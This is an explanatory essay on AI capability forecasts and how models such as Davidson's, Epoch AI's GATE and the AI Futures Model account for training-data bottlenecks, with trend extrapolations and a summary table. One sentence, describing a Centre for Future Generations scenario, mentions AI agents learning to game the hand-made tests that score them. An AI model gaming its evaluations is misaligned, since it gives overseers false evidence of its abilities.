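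The August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes a simple forecast of this type. It asks when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He expects the gain to double every five months, and puts the milestone at 20 times the unaided speed, a gain of 19:

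log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That calculation gives spring 2028. A data shortage would lengthen the doubling time. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would move to early 2030.

The project also extrapolated time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is less reassuring about data, because a data shortage that held back the models would slow all three trends.

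In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt explains why a forecast based on past trends might not need a separate term for data. He thought that better RL environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, whereas the people he was answering expected progress to surge once labs replaced the poor environments they had used to scale up RL. A steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which can seem to the people working on it big enough to break the trend. Better environments are therefore part of what keeps progress on trend, and labs would need an unusually large improvement to rise above it.

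One objection is that labs had only just begun to take the quality of environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort has to come from other projects, which were probably not much less useful, so the net gain is only the difference in usefulness. He also estimated that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress, which fits the 10.7-fold annual growth that Crox reported. An equally valuable improvement in environments would therefore bring AI forward by only about six months.

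The same reasoning counts against automatically adding a delay for data. Developers struggled to get good data throughout the period in which forecasters measured the trend, so the trend already reflects the time and money they spent on it. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a delay for data counts the same difficulty twice. An extra delay is justified only if data is about to become harder to get, relative to the effort going into it, than it was during that period.

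That could happen if one source of data runs out before developers have another ready. Greenblatt accepts that advances could dwindle, or that apparent exponential growth could be the early part of an S-curve. He also expects methods of making data to help models built several years later less than other algorithmic advances do, so developers would have to keep finding new methods.

How much a gap between sources matters depends on whether progress pauses or slows for good. Suppose time horizons normally double every four months. After a year without progress, they would be three doublings behind, at an eighth of the trend. If the old pace then resumed, every later milestone would come one year late. A permanent slowdown is worse because the delay keeps growing. Going from one-hour tasks to thousand-hour tasks takes about ten doublings, which would take 80 months instead of 40 if each doubling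 took eight months.

### Has the trend held since 2024?

Developers have already faced one such change. Forethought thinks the limited supply of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, but new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace.

The measured trends show no dip around that time. Astral Codex Ten finds only two kinks in AI trends, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Kokotajlo estimates that horizons have since doubled about every four months, and notes that scores on other benchmarks also began rising faster.

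RL therefore seems to have done more than replace the gains that labs were losing from web text. This is a slight problem for Greenblatt's argument, since a new source of training material did speed up progress. He agrees that RL and reasoning models probably put 2025 somewhat above trend. But he counts only about two massive breaks in the past 20 years: deep learning at scale, starting with AlexNet, and perhaps the scaling of pretraining, starting with GPT-1. At that rate, a forecaster should allow for roughly one such break per decade.

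Kokotajlo attributed the speedup to the rapid growth of RL, which can't continue at that pace once RL uses most of the compute. So in December 2025, he thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two.

The evidence so far suggests that progress is not slowing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was rising by 15 points a year. Epoch AI had found about the same rate for April 2024 to December 2025. METR's assessment of Anthropic found faster progress after October 2025 than before. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

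Progress has been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, but that doesn't point to a data shortage. The comparison mixes measures as different as revenue, benchmark scores and public interest in AI, and part of the shortfall comes from the project's lower estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

Still, this is only one change of data source, and RL was ready when labs needed it. We can't infer from its success what will be ready if training on easily checked tasks stops improving models.

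Research judgement would be a more revealing test because so little data records it. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste. If the finding holds up, scarce data has been less of an obstacle to learning research judgement than critics expected. However, P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and the hardest judgements to learn are probably those that nobody can check for years.

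### How do published models treat data?

Davidson's compute-centric model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's model covers software and compute "but not data/environments", which he lists as a limitation. His central guess is that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. In a simplified version of the model without help from AI, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

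The model could account for scarce data by widening the gap. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson mentions that AI may master some tasks long before others partly because training data for them is easier to get. If a lack of data on the remaining tasks made the gap ten times wider, crossing it would take two more years in the simplified version. This assumes more compute can eventually make up for any missing data, which is reasonable for tasks an AI can practise on its own but not for tasks that depend on the results of a five-year drug trial.

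Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links AI to the wider economy. Investment buys chips and research, these increase effective compute, and more effective compute automates more tasks. The economy then grows, which pays for further investment. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's median settings predict human-level AI in 2034. Users can make it harder to expand the supply of chips, but the model has no equivalent setting for data. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving data out could make the forecasts too optimistic, especially for tasks that involve the physical world or experiments, and lists data requirements as a subject for future work.

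The AI Futures Model starts from trends in AI capabilities instead of comparisons with the brain. It has no separate variable for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, adjusts for this outside the model. In December 2025 he moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for data bottlenecks. He didn't say how much of the shift was for data, but guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He kept this adjustment in August 2026.

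Kokotajlo's faster forecast may depend on data even more. He thinks scaled-up versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research, even without learning as efficiently as people. But he imagines training them on a far more diverse set of environments, many with much longer tasks than today's. His model doesn't calculate whether anyone could build those environments in time.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario in which data is one cause of slow progress. Developers exhaust the good text on the web, synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and agents learn to game the hand-made tests that score them. The scenario describes how a data shortage could slow AI, but not how likely a shortage is.

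| Forecast | How it represents data |
|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | A discount, with no figure |
| Davidson's model | Absent |
| *GATE* | Absent, though Epoch AI names it as a limitation |
| AI Futures Model | No separate variable; assumed to keep pace with algorithms |
| Lifland's own forecast | A discount, as part of a shift of about a year and a half |
| Centre for Future Generations | A cause of slow progress in one scenario |

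None of these forecasts treats data as a separate variable. Doing so would require estimates of how many good tasks another million dollars buys, how much models improve from training on them, and how long the work takes. Labs could supply some of these numbers but publish very few.

For now, the best method depends on the kind of work. For coding and much of AI research, the measured trend is the better guide, with a modest allowance for the chance that the next source of data comes late. The trend is a poor guide to management or long scientific projects because benchmarks contain so few tasks of that kind. For those, it is better to ask when developers began collecting the data and how long they must wait for results.
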